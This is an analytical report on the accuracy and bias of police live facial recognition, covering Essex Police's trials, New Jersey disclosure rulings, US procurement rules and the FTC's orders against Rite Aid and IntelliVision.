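The two studies agree more closely about ethnicity than their significance tests suggest. Both found that the system recognised Black people more often than White people. The same advantage in similarity scores changes the recognition rate more when the system recognises only half the people, because more of them score close to the threshold. If the scores follow a normal curve, an advantage that raises TPIR from 87.6% to 90.8%, as in the laboratory's test, would raise it from 50% to about 57%, which is most of the difference Cambridge found.

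The laboratory's largest gap was between Black men, at 94.3%, and White men, at 86.5%. This gap is about three times its standard error, which would be strong evidence if the laboratory had planned to compare only those two groups. But it compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together, and chance would produce differences that large 15% of the time. More of the Black recruits also walked on the Piccadilly Circus day, when the system recognised people most often, and the laboratory says this contributed to the differences.

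Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that the system is more likely to identify a wanted person who passes the cameras if that person is Black, and that this should be investigated further. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause. Jennings records no examination of the training data that could have tested this explanation.

In December 2025, the force told the county's data ethics committee about the conflicting results. According to the Essex Centre for Data Analytics' *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee suggested that the force bring the two research teams together to explain the differences. The force instead says that it asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, to interpret the results.

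### False positives and the choice of threshold

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is too reassuring when it states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentified people. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each of the six had a 25% chance of being Black, four or more would be Black about 4% of the time. Jennings reports no such disparity at threshold 55, so the misidentifications may have happened at lower thresholds.

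The National Physical Laboratory found significant differences in false positives at threshold 50 but not at 55. Five of the seven false alerts at 55 were apparently for the same Black woman, and the laboratory acknowledged that seven was too few to reveal demographic variation. The lack of a significant difference at 55 therefore does not show that the bias disappears at that threshold.

At threshold 50, the laboratory's verdict depended on the length of the watchlist. Black women had an FPIR of 2.67% on the full list of 180,000. Dividing by ten gave 0.27% for a list of 18,000. This exceeds the College of Policing's guideline of 0.1%, so the laboratory judged the algorithm inequitable. Dividing by a hundred gave 0.03% for a list of 1,800, so the laboratory judged it equitable at that length. Both verdicts depend on the assumption that false positives increase in proportion to the length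 of the list. The laboratory did not check this by replaying the video with a shorter list.

The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower its threshold. Taylor used the laboratory's figures and advised that lowering it from 55 to 51 would identify only 1.7 percentage points more of the listed people, which might not be worth a 0.23-point rise in false alarms. That rise is for a list of 180,000. On a typical Essex watchlist of 2,000, it would be about one extra false alert in 39,000 passes, or roughly one per busy deployment. The benefit could also be larger than Taylor's figure if conditions in Essex are closer to those in the Cambridge study. Essex Police kept the threshold at 55.

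### Four false alerts and a failed explanation

The force had already found evidence that its system was missing people on the watchlist. On 19 October 2024, its cameras scanned 39,401 faces in Southend-on-Sea and produced five alerts, one of which led officers to approach the wrong person. Staff later replayed the video at a threshold of 40 and got the same five alerts plus four new ones, all apparently for people on the watchlist. Jennings concluded that nothing was wrong with the software. But if the four new matches were correct, the live system had found at most half of the listed people who walked past. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised TPIR only from 89% to 95%.

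The staff mainly set out to explain the false alert. They found that somebody had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph, and blamed the thumbnail's low resolution. Corsight reconfigured the software to reject images below a certain quality, and Jennings wrote that this would prevent a repeat. In May 2025, the force told Computer Weekly that a low-quality photo, not bias, had caused the false alert, and that it had resolved the issue.

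The force could have tested that explanation directly by replacing the thumbnail with the original and replaying the same video. If the false alert had disappeared, that would have shown the thumbnail was a necessary part of the cause. Jennings records no such test, and the force deletes its video after about a month. The remaining test was to see whether false alerts would stop once the software rejected poor images.

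They did not stop. Jennings describes three more in August 2025:

| Date | Watchlist image | Match | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 1.9 kilobytes | Score not given | Consistent with it, but the new filter had failed |
| 23 August | 9 kilobytes; Jennings calls the quality reasonable | 55.19; the two people looked alike | A slightly higher threshold would have prevented the alert |
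| 26 August | 216 kilobytes; side view of a missing child | 75.46; the two people looked alike | Contradicts it |

The image of the missing child was more than twice the recommended minimum size of 100 kilobytes. Its score was also unusually high. With frontal photographs, the National Physical Laboratory saw no false alert above 61. It found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false positives, so only about one in 57 of the false alerts at threshold 55 should score 75 or more. The side view plausibly explains the high score, but checking an image's file size would not detect the angle of the head.

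After these alerts, the force required a watchlist face to be at least 100 pixels wide and raised the minimum size of a face in the live image from 50 pixels to 60. These rules are better than a minimum file size because they apply to the face itself. Neither would reject a large, sharp picture of a face in profile, though a measurement of head pose could. According to ecda, the force told the ethics committee in December 2025 that poor-quality images were still the main reason for its false positives.

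Jennings does not mention using Corsight's explanation module on any of the four alerts. A heat map might have indicated which features produced the match on 26 August, and the force could have tested this by editing the photograph or replacing it with a frontal one.

The true number of false alerts is also uncertain. Jennings counts four in 76 deployments and about 2.59 million faces, whereas the laboratory's rate for a list of 2,000 would give about 50. That rate comes from only three people, none of them White, while most people in Essex are White. The force's system may also count one person as several faces. Or the force may count a false alert only when officers approach somebody, which would leave out alerts that an operator dismissed on the screen.

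### The pause and the return to use

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025, the day of the match with the missing child's picture. Jennings gives two reasons in the same assessment. He writes in one place that the force paused to investigate the false alerts, and in another that it paused to deal with the bias found in the Cambridge study. The force gave only the second reason in its public explanation and in its statement to Computer Weekly for *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

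Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition because of potential accuracy and bias risks, before the Information Commissioner's Office audited it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). By that account, Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* is wrong to attribute the pause to the audit. The false alerts and the Cambridge results, which are both evidence about the system's outputs, may both have contributed to the pause, and its date suggests that the alerts at least determined the timing.

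During the pause, Corsight told the force that it had changed the algorithm to reduce the difference in recognition rates. Jennings gives no measurements from before and after the change. If Corsight made the change after the National Physical Laboratory's test, the laboratory's results describe an earlier version of the software. The force still relied on those results when it decided to keep the threshold at 55.

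The force also looked for bias in the alerts, stops and arrests from past deployments and found none. But it does not routinely record the demographic makeup of its watchlists, so it cannot tell whether a group received more alerts because the software recognised its members more easily or because more of them were on the list. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the force had told the committee in November that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed.

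Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Essex and Kent Police now share a policy for using the technology. By late July, the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false positive, according to a company announcement reported by Biometric Update. Those figures do not establish that the changes worked, because at the false-positive rate Jennings recorded before the pause, that many scans would have had about a 58% chance of producing no false positives.

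ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) reports 173 alerts over the same period, or one for every 2,000 faces, up from one for every 7,400 before the pause. The rate may have risen because the system is recognising more people, the watchlists are longer, or the force is counting faces differently. The force would have to send another group of known people past its cameras to find out whether the software still recognises Black people more often.

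## New Jersey courts: what a defendant may see

New Jersey courts have ruled twice on a question the South Wales judgment left open, which is what a person accused of a crime may see. In 2023, an appeals court granted a robbery defendant everything he requested about the face search that led to him, including the software's source code. In June 2026, the state's Supreme Court granted a murder defendant most of the same items, but he can get the source code only if he can show why he needs it.

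### The robbery case and its thirteen items

On 29 November 2019, a man pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from camera footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department instead. A detective there took another still, searched for the face and identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee then picked Arteaga's photograph from a set of six, as did the shop's manager, who had not been present at the robbery.

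Arteaga's lawyer asked the prosecution for thirteen items. The New Jersey Appellate Division lists them all in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

| Kind of evidence | Items | What a defendant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the tools | 1: name, maker, version and year of the software; 11: size, sources and upkeep of the photo database | Which published tests apply, and whom the search could return |
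| Outcome evidence | 4: error rates and how testers calculated them; 5: results in NIST's tests | How often the software makes mistakes under test conditions |
| Records of use | 6 and 7: the original photo and any edited copies; 8: the matching photo and its score; 9: the scale of the scores; 10: the candidate list; 12 and 13: the analyst's report, name and training | What the police did, and whom they passed over |
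| Internals | 2: source code; 3: "measurements, nodal points, or other unique identifying marks" and their weights | In principle, why the software scored a face highly |

The prosecution handed over items 8 and 10. The trial judge refused the rest, partly because the New York police held them and partly because the state would rely on the two witnesses at trial, not on the software.

The Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of the other eleven items. Its best argument was that if the software picks the wrong man and police build the set of photographs around him, the witness cannot pick the robber because his photograph is not there. The software's errors can therefore affect the witnesses' evidence even if the jury never hears about the search. The court still allowed the prosecution to use both identifications.

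The list of thirteen items included neither the training data nor the network's parameters, though the defence's own expert had declared that understanding the model and the data used to train it was critical to judging the result. *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (Lerer, 2025) identifies him as Derek Riley, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee School of Engineering.

### Measurements that may not exist

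Item 3 is based on an older kind of face recognition. The Appellate Division, relying on a 2013 law journal note, described an algorithm that finds "nodal points", the peaks and valleys of a face, and compares them with those in other pictures. In a brief for the state's public defender in the later murder case, Lerer explains that older systems mapped the distances between features. Newer ones pass the image through a neural network that produces a template.

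No number in a template represents the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes, and the software uses the landmarks it finds on a face only to straighten the photograph. If the New York police used a neural network, a prosecutor could comply fully with the order on item 3 by truthfully answering that no such list exists. Handing over the template and the network's parameters instead would give the defence many numbers but no explanation of the match.

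Source code explains less about a neural network than about the DNA analysis software in *State v. Pickett* (2021), the murder case from which the Appellate Division took its reasoning. The judges in *Pickett* described source code as human-made instructions that may contain bugs, which fits a program whose calculation rules were written out by programmers. A neural network's code specifies the arithmetic, but which faces score as similar depends on the parameters produced by training. An expert who has the code without the parameters cannot reproduce any score. An expert with a working copy of the software can repeat the search and alter the photograph to see what changes, without reading the code. The code could still reveal ordinary mistakes in the steps around the network, such as cropping the face or sorting the candidates.

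Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the murder case, also doubted the value of items 2 and 3. *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State* (Signorelli, 2025) quotes his view that they "would not be particularly useful" because people cannot readily interpret these networks. His concession is more persuasive because he argued for disclosure in general.

### What Arteaga received

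Before the appeal, Arteaga had received the New York search report, the stills, the top ten candidates for each still, with their scores, and an analyst's handwritten notes. Many of the results contained two sets of candidates for the same image, so the police had apparently used two databases or two programs.

Arteaga never received the eleven further items. The state had told the appeals court that he should subpoena the information himself, but had not claimed that it couldn't get the information. After losing, prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search was done in New York, beyond the New Jersey court's reach, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use*. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty in return for a sentence he had almost finished serving, and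 told the Monitor he wanted to get home to his children. The plea ended the case before a judge decided what should happen if the state failed to comply.

The ruling may have helped other defendants. Arteaga says a stranger in a courthouse cell hugged him and said he was going home because of the ruling. But Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit, told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

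### Two searches with different results

The murder case concerned the shooting of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on 5 June 2021. The next day, an informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded about two blocks from the scene, recognised a man as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile photograph through a face search shared by New York and New Jersey police, and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The informant later confirmed from a police photograph that Miles was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister, a former girlfriend and a local man then picked him out in other footage from that evening. Nobody has identified him as the shooter.

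Miles's lawyer copied Arteaga's thirteen items word for word, and the trial judge ordered all of them. The state produced four pages of search results and a letter in which the State Police said they had no record of a request. The four pages contain two lists of ten candidates each, which Lerer attributes to software from different companies:

| Software | Where Miles appears |
|---|---|
| NEC | Eighth |
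| Rank One | First to fifth, in five different photographs |

The officer's report did not mention that one of the searches ranked other people above Miles. His lawyer can now ask whether the police investigated any of them, and why they preferred one list to the other.

The Rank One result looks much stronger, but the five photographs are not independent confirmations. If Miles merely resembles the man in the profile picture, all five are likely to score highly. Having several photographs in the database also gives a person more chances to appear. If each photograph of a stranger had a 10% chance of reaching the list, and those chances were independent, at least one of five would reach it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Photographs of the same face are not independent, so the real figure would be between 10% and 41%. Still, an accurate algorithm should put all five photographs at the top if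 Miles was the right man.

NEC's result is harder to explain if both programs searched the same photographs. NEC's software may have been old, like its 2014 algorithm that failed to match NIST's two photographs of John Lennon. With the version numbers, Miles's lawyer could look up how each program performed in NIST's tests and judge which list deserves more weight. Lerer notes that the lists contain no scores, so nobody can tell whether Miles, who ranked eighth, scored close to the top candidate or far below.

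The person who reviews such a list can also make mistakes. Lerer cites a National Academy of Sciences calculation that a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of 50 such faces. The same formula gives about 10% for a list of ten. When his case reached the Supreme Court, Miles did not know who had reviewed his lists or what training they had.

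Records of edits to a search photograph can be even more revealing. In *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues describe New York police analysts pasting another person's eyes into a photograph before searching. One analyst searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because the suspect looked like him. A defence lawyer who saw the submitted image would notice the substitution immediately, but could not discover it from the source code.

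### The arguments over disclosure

Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant. Signorelli (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey*, says that the informant had also supplied an address and a description of the girlfriend's car, which would have led police to Miles anyway. The later witnesses knew him and identified him in surveillance footage, not in a photograph the software had found. Signorelli adds that some of the thirteen items concern outdated technology or "simply do not exist".

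This argument is stronger than it would have been in Arteaga's case, where the witnesses barely knew the robber and chose from photographs that police had assembled around the software's candidate. The officer in Miles's case was trying to identify the person in an Instagram picture, and even a perfect search could only have named that person. The informant linked the picture to the man in the video.

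The state also did not plan to present the match at trial, so it did not need a hearing on whether the software was reliable. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), Minnesota prosecutors did want to use a match as evidence. As Signorelli acknowledges, the judge excluded it because the program did not consistently produce accurate results, although the experts agreed that face recognition can be reliable.

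Miles's lawyer replied that the police had fixed on him too early and that the other candidates might include the killer. Lerer compared the software to an informant. If a person had given police Miles's name, the defence could ask about that person's reliability and motives. The comparison only partly helps the defence, because New Jersey law also lets police keep an informant's identity secret, a privilege Disler and Reilly (2025) cited in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*. They wanted courts to release source code only when the search had created an intolerable risk of a mistaken identification, and warned that small police forces might have neither the resources nor the right to produce another company's software.

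Frascella and colleagues, writing for two digital rights groups and an association of defence lawyers, preferred to compare the software to a drug-detection dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must be able to challenge a dog's reliability, for example by contesting its training or certification. The comparison is a good argument for disclosing test results but a weaker one for disclosing source code, because a dog cannot explain why it barked and a court has to judge it by how well it performs.

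New Jersey's attorney general supported the prosecution on source code but conceded that the state should disclose basic information about a search, including the submitted image and the matches. So by the time the Supreme Court heard the case, the main dispute was over how much more a defendant could get.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

Writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), Fasciale rejected both the fixed list of thirteen items and the claim that the search was irrelevant. The state must identify the software, its maker, version and year, the database and the operator, and provide key performance measures. It must also disclose how police used these tools, including the original photograph, any edited copies and the matches. Miles could use this material to challenge the identifications and the investigation, or to argue that someone else was guilty. Fasciale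 called such basic information the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

The order covers NIST's results, but for other error rates the opinion mentions only publicly available documentation. A defendant may therefore learn little about accuracy if nobody has published tests of the version police used.

The court reversed the order for source code "without prejudice", which means that Miles can ask again. The trial judge had skipped the test from *Pickett*, which Fasciale had written as an appeals judge. It has two steps:

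1. Whoever wants to withhold the information must show good cause, for example that it is proprietary.
2. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it.

At the second step, the judge considers four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports it;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property, for example by restricting who may see the material;
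- any other relevant facts of the case.

Miles had offered no expert of his own, and his lawyer told the Supreme Court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The opinion does not rule separately on the facial measurements in item 3, but it applies the same test to any proprietary information.

Fasciale let the trial judge choose a remedy if the state fails to produce the required material. The judge may well have to do so, since the State Police have no record of the search. Lerer had suggested that a jury instruction might be enough if the missing evidence turned out to be unimportant.

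### What an expert would have to show

A request for source code is unlikely to succeed without explaining why the code is needed. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), an appeals court refused to order disclosure of a ballistics program's algorithms because the defence had given no concrete reason for needing them. Arteaga had Riley's declaration, which Fasciale cited as an example of the evidence missing from Miles's case.

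An expert for Miles would need to start with the version numbers and test results that the state now has to provide, then identify a question that can't be answered from them, perhaps why the two lists disagree. If NIST had found both versions accurate and both had searched the same photographs, the disagreement could plausibly come from a fault in how one program assembled its list. The expert could ask to inspect that part of the code under a protective order, which would make the request specific and limit the risk to the company.

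A request for code to find out why a network rated two faces as similar would be much weaker, and prosecutors could quote King against it. The expert would do better to ask for a working copy of the software, or for the police to run more searches under supervision, for example with other pictures from the same Instagram account. If NEC's software kept ranking the same strangers above Miles, his lawyer could put that evidence to the officer who reported a positive match.

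## US purchasing rules and consumer-protection orders

Tybear Miles has to persuade a judge that he needs a company's source code, but a public body buying face recognition software can make access a condition of the contract and choose another supplier if the company refuses. American rules written since 2020 direct public bodies to use this power mainly to obtain tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over records, but normally acts after a company has harmed or misled people.

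### What public buyers must ask for

Washington State's 2020 face recognition law includes a section on testing, the Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020). It requires state and local agencies to make their suppliers provide an interface "to enable legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups.

Federal agencies follow two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that biometric identification by law enforcement and one-to-many searches in public places are high-impact.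 *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers AI contracts. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

| Demand | Washington's testing section | M-25-21 (using AI) | M-25-22 (buying AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Supplier must make independent tests possible | Agency must test before deployment and keep monitoring | Supplier must give "the access and time necessary" for independent evaluation |
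| Documents | Tester must give the supplier its method and data | Impact assessment, including a summary of the training data | Contract must describe the supplier's own testing |
| Explanations | None | Policies should favour "inherently more explainable" models where possible | Encouraged, through documentation |
| Internal access | Supplier may withhold proprietary data | Not required | Only as far as the evaluation needs it |
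| Who checks | Any independent tester; the section names nobody | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB can ask for reports | The agency |

Under Washington's law, the supplier chooses the interface, and that choice affects how much a tester can learn. If the interface returns only "match" or "no match", the tester can count errors at one threshold. If it returns similarity scores, the tester can calculate errors at every threshold and also make occlusion maps.

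When a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the supplier has ninety days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. The legislature set no figure for "material". The tester must give the supplier its data and method in enough detail to reproduce the test. This helps the supplier find the fault, but it also lets the supplier tune its software to the test photographs. A second test on the same photographs could then overstate the improvement. A tester could avoid this by disclosing one set of photographs and keeping another for the retest.

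Other parts of the law put duties on the agency. The *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), a guide from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, says that an agency must test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, such as those about housing, credit or criminal justice. Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* adds that the agency must first publish a report for public comment that names the supplier or version and describes the system's limitations. A resident who knows the version could look for published tests before the agency buys anything. But the law includes exemptions for airports, seaports and driver's licences, according to the chapter's contents list, the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020).

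### Testing when the supplier keeps its secrets

M-25-21 addresses the problem that South Wales Police faced. An agency without access to "the underlying AI source code, models, or data" must find another way to test the system. OMB suggests, for example, querying the system and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier evaluation data and obtaining the results. The agency must therefore test the system even if the supplier refuses to disclose its internals.

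Sending the data to the supplier is a much weaker option, because the supplier then sees the test photographs and reports its own score. OMB's M-25-22 discourages this. Agencies must use test data they have defined themselves, and OMB advises against giving the supplier access to it. An agency may still let the supplier run the tests, but it must watch closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

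The impact assessment in M-25-21 comes closer to what Bridges's expert wanted. It must summarise the data used to develop, train and test the system, including any information in the data about legally protected groups. A reviewer who took no part in the development then comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. However, the reviewer does not have to examine the data behind the summary, so such an assessment could have repeated NEC's assurance that its training photographs covered a wide spectrum of ethnicities without anyone checking the photographs.

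The memoranda set minimal requirements for explanations. M-25-22 defines explainability as an agency's ability "to provide evidence or reasons for system output". Like the first of NIST's four principles, this definition does not require the reasons to be correct.

Contract terms could do more than the memoranda require. M-25-22 does not specify what "access" means, so an agency that expects to need a working copy of the software, or the network's parameters, can write that into the contract. OMB also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to go back to the old version if the new one fails. Such terms would help with the problem British police had when suppliers kept replacing the versions of the software that had been tested.

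M-25-21 directs agencies to share the code and model weights of custom-developed AI with one another, including any they bought. A second agency could then analyse a model that the first had commissioned. But a contract can prevent this sharing, and the rule does not cover off-the-shelf face recognition products.

### Evidence that agencies complied

The Department of Homeland Security adopted its own face recognition rule, Directive 026-11, in September 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the department's uses "must be thoroughly tested". ID Tech's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025) reports that the directive also requires tests for bias, gives US citizens the right to opt out when the purpose is not law enforcement, and bans using a match as the sole basis for enforcement action.

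The Department of Homeland Security published a report on its use of face recognition in January 2025, with performance figures. The report is some evidence of compliance, but the department was reporting on itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Homeland Security released update report on use of face recognition* mentions overseers such as the Privacy Office, but these are also part of the department.

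The Department of Homeland Security took the directive off its website shortly after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*, and now labels the page as archived. Removal alone does not repeal the directive, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the department considers itself bound by it.

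The department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, awarded a further contract for software from the face recognition company Clearview on 5 September 2025, worth up to $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. M-25-22 does not cover that contract because it applies only to solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, or from 30 September. M-25-22 would apply if ICE later used an option to extend the contract. M-25-21 covers existing systems as well as new ones, so its testing duty does not depend on when ICE signed.

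Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed M-25-21's minimum practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, but the memorandum does not require it to publish test results or impact assessments.

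The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in 2026 that M-25-21 is hard to implement consistently because it leaves so much to each agency. This criticism of the design is reasonable, but it does not show how many agencies tested their face recognition systems or what they found.

### Rite Aid's untested system

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, asked almost nothing of the suppliers of its face recognition system. The system compared customers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Staff received alerts on their phones, most often with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

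In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. The supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifications. Rite Aid then ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts, expanded to more stores, and later switched to a second supplier, again without obtaining any test results. Rite Aid never checked whether errors varied by race or sex.

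Rite Aid had no test results, so the FTC used the system's logs, making this a case of internal analysis. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the watchlist. More than 2,000 alerts came shortly before or after an alert for the same person in a distant location. One image uploaded in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts from this image, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

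An investigator can find false alerts this way without knowing who any of the customers were, but cannot calculate an error rate, because a false alert in the right city looks like a correct one. Rite Aid's records could not provide the rate either, because staff had recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

The agency also used the similarity scores to look for bias. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where White people were, and the same was true of alerts for people on the watchlist with typically female names. This is indirect evidence of a demographic differential, but worse cameras or lighting in some stores could also have lowered the scores. A test with known people in the same stores could have separated these causes, but Rite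 Aid had never run one.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Alder reported in the HIPAA Journal that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. Rite Aid described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, although a single watchlist image had set off alerts in more than 130 stores. Whether a programme counts as a pilot matters to federal buyers because M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them.

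### The order against Rite Aid

The settlement, the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, bans the company from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs it had collected, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Before it uses any other automated biometric surveillance system on customers, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it must do the following:

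- Test the system before deployment and at least once a year, with consenting people and under conditions that closely match real use.
- Measure how often the outputs are wrong, whether the rate varies significantly between groups, and what contributes to the errors.
- Review where the training data came from, how closely it resembles the data in use, and how well it represents the customers by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age and disability.
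- Require suppliers by contract to provide "all information and materials necessary" for the assessment.

The British court had left South Wales Police free to investigate bias without the training data, but Rite Aid has to investigate both the error rates and the training data. If a supplier kept its data secret, Rite Aid could not complete the assessment and would have to find another supplier or do without the system. The FTC thus used its power over the buyer to obtain evidence from suppliers it had not sued.

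The ban has left little chance to apply this arrangement to face recognition. The arrangement also relies on Rite Aid to judge the evidence and report to its own board, though the company may not deploy a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its outputs are likely to be accurate.

The order also requires explanations, mostly of what people did. When staff act against a customer, Rite Aid must normally give the customer a notice explaining how that action relates to the system's output. If the customer complains, Rite Aid must investigate whether the match was wrong and what probably caused the mistake. It could do that by repeating the comparison with a better photograph, without any map of the face.

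### IntelliVision's claims about bias and training data

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security products. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a complaint that the commissioners approved in December 2024, quotes the company's website as promising "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The agency compared such claims with three kinds of evidence:

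| Claim | Evidence against it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among NIST's 100 best algorithms by false non-match rate in December 2023 | Outcome test |
| No gender or racial bias | NIST's results differed by sex and region of birth; the company had no tests to support the claim | Outcome test and missing documents |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies | Internal fact |

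The figure of 100,000 people served as regulatory evidence only for the charge that IntelliVision had misdescribed its training data. Outcome tests could not have established the figure, because the number of people in a training set cannot be inferred from error rates. Counting image files would not have been enough either, since twenty altered copies per person would turn 100,000 people into two million images. IntelliVision also advertised training on "millions of images", but of these two claims the FTC challenged only the one about faces. An auditor checking such a claim needs to count distinct people, which requires records of who is in each image.

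Nothing in the complaint shows how the agency learned the figure. The agency can legally demand documents and answers from companies, and the settlement expressly preserves that power, but IntelliVision may have provided the information voluntarily. People outside the company and the agency cannot check the figure, although anyone can look up the NIST results in the complaint. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the figure, and because the case settled, no court examined it.

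The agency did not use the count to prove bias, and its charges about bias and accuracy did not depend on it.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the only or best definition of "bias". It might also depend on what the developers intended, or how diligently they tried to avoid disparities during training. IntelliVision had not said which meaning it used, so in his view it had to support its claim under every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates. An outcome test can settle a claim about equal error rates, but an investigator would need internal documents, and perhaps the training data, to settle one about intentions or diligence.

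Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported on 14 January that the FTC's order against IntelliVision was final. The version the commissioners approved in December requires the company to have competent and reliable testing behind any claim about accuracy or lack of bias. IntelliVision must record how many images and how many different people each test used, and whether anyone altered the images. It must also keep results that contradict its claims and produce records within ten days of a written request. These duties concern test data, and the order does not specifically prohibit false claims about the size of a training set, although the FTC had just charged IntelliVision with making one.

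### Access by contract and by compulsion

An enforcer can act without a company's agreement, but it often acts late. Rite Aid had switched off its system more than three years before the complaint, and IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of bias for about five years. An enforcer can also collect only existing records, so it could not obtain results from tests Rite Aid had never run. A buyer that follows M-25-22 can require the supplier to cooperate with such tests while the system is in use.

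To bring a deception case, the agency also needs a claim to disprove. IntelliVision provided one by promoting its training data. Rite Aid's suppliers had disclaimed the accuracy of their software, and the agency brought its case against the retailer alone. A supplier that publishes nothing about its training data is therefore safer from a deception charge than one that publishes a false figure. A buyer can still request the information and refuse to pay without it.

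Suppliers can also refuse a buyer's terms. NEC kept its training data secret from South Wales Police even during a lawsuit, and a small police force that insists on seeing such data may find that nobody will sell to it. Washington's law reduces this problem for testing because it makes nearly every state and local agency ask suppliers to allow independent tests, so a supplier that refuses loses most of the state's public market.

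## Conformity assessment: security laboratories and the EU AI Act

A certifier can insist on evidence more easily than a single buyer, because a supplier that refuses gets no certificate. Security laboratories already certify products that recognise faces and fingerprints. Some evaluations include the source code, while others use only a working copy of the product. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require some face recognition systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which establishes whether they meet the law's requirements. An outside assessor will be able to demand the trained model only after every other reasonable method has proved insufficient.

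### Testing with fake faces and fingers

A photograph or mask of the right person can fool an accurate face matcher because it resembles that person. Standards bodies use the term presentation attack for showing a sensor a fake or altered face, finger or other body part. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how laboratories test a product's defences against such attacks and report the results. It sets no pass mark, and neither does the testing standard that Essex Police said its algorithm had "passed".

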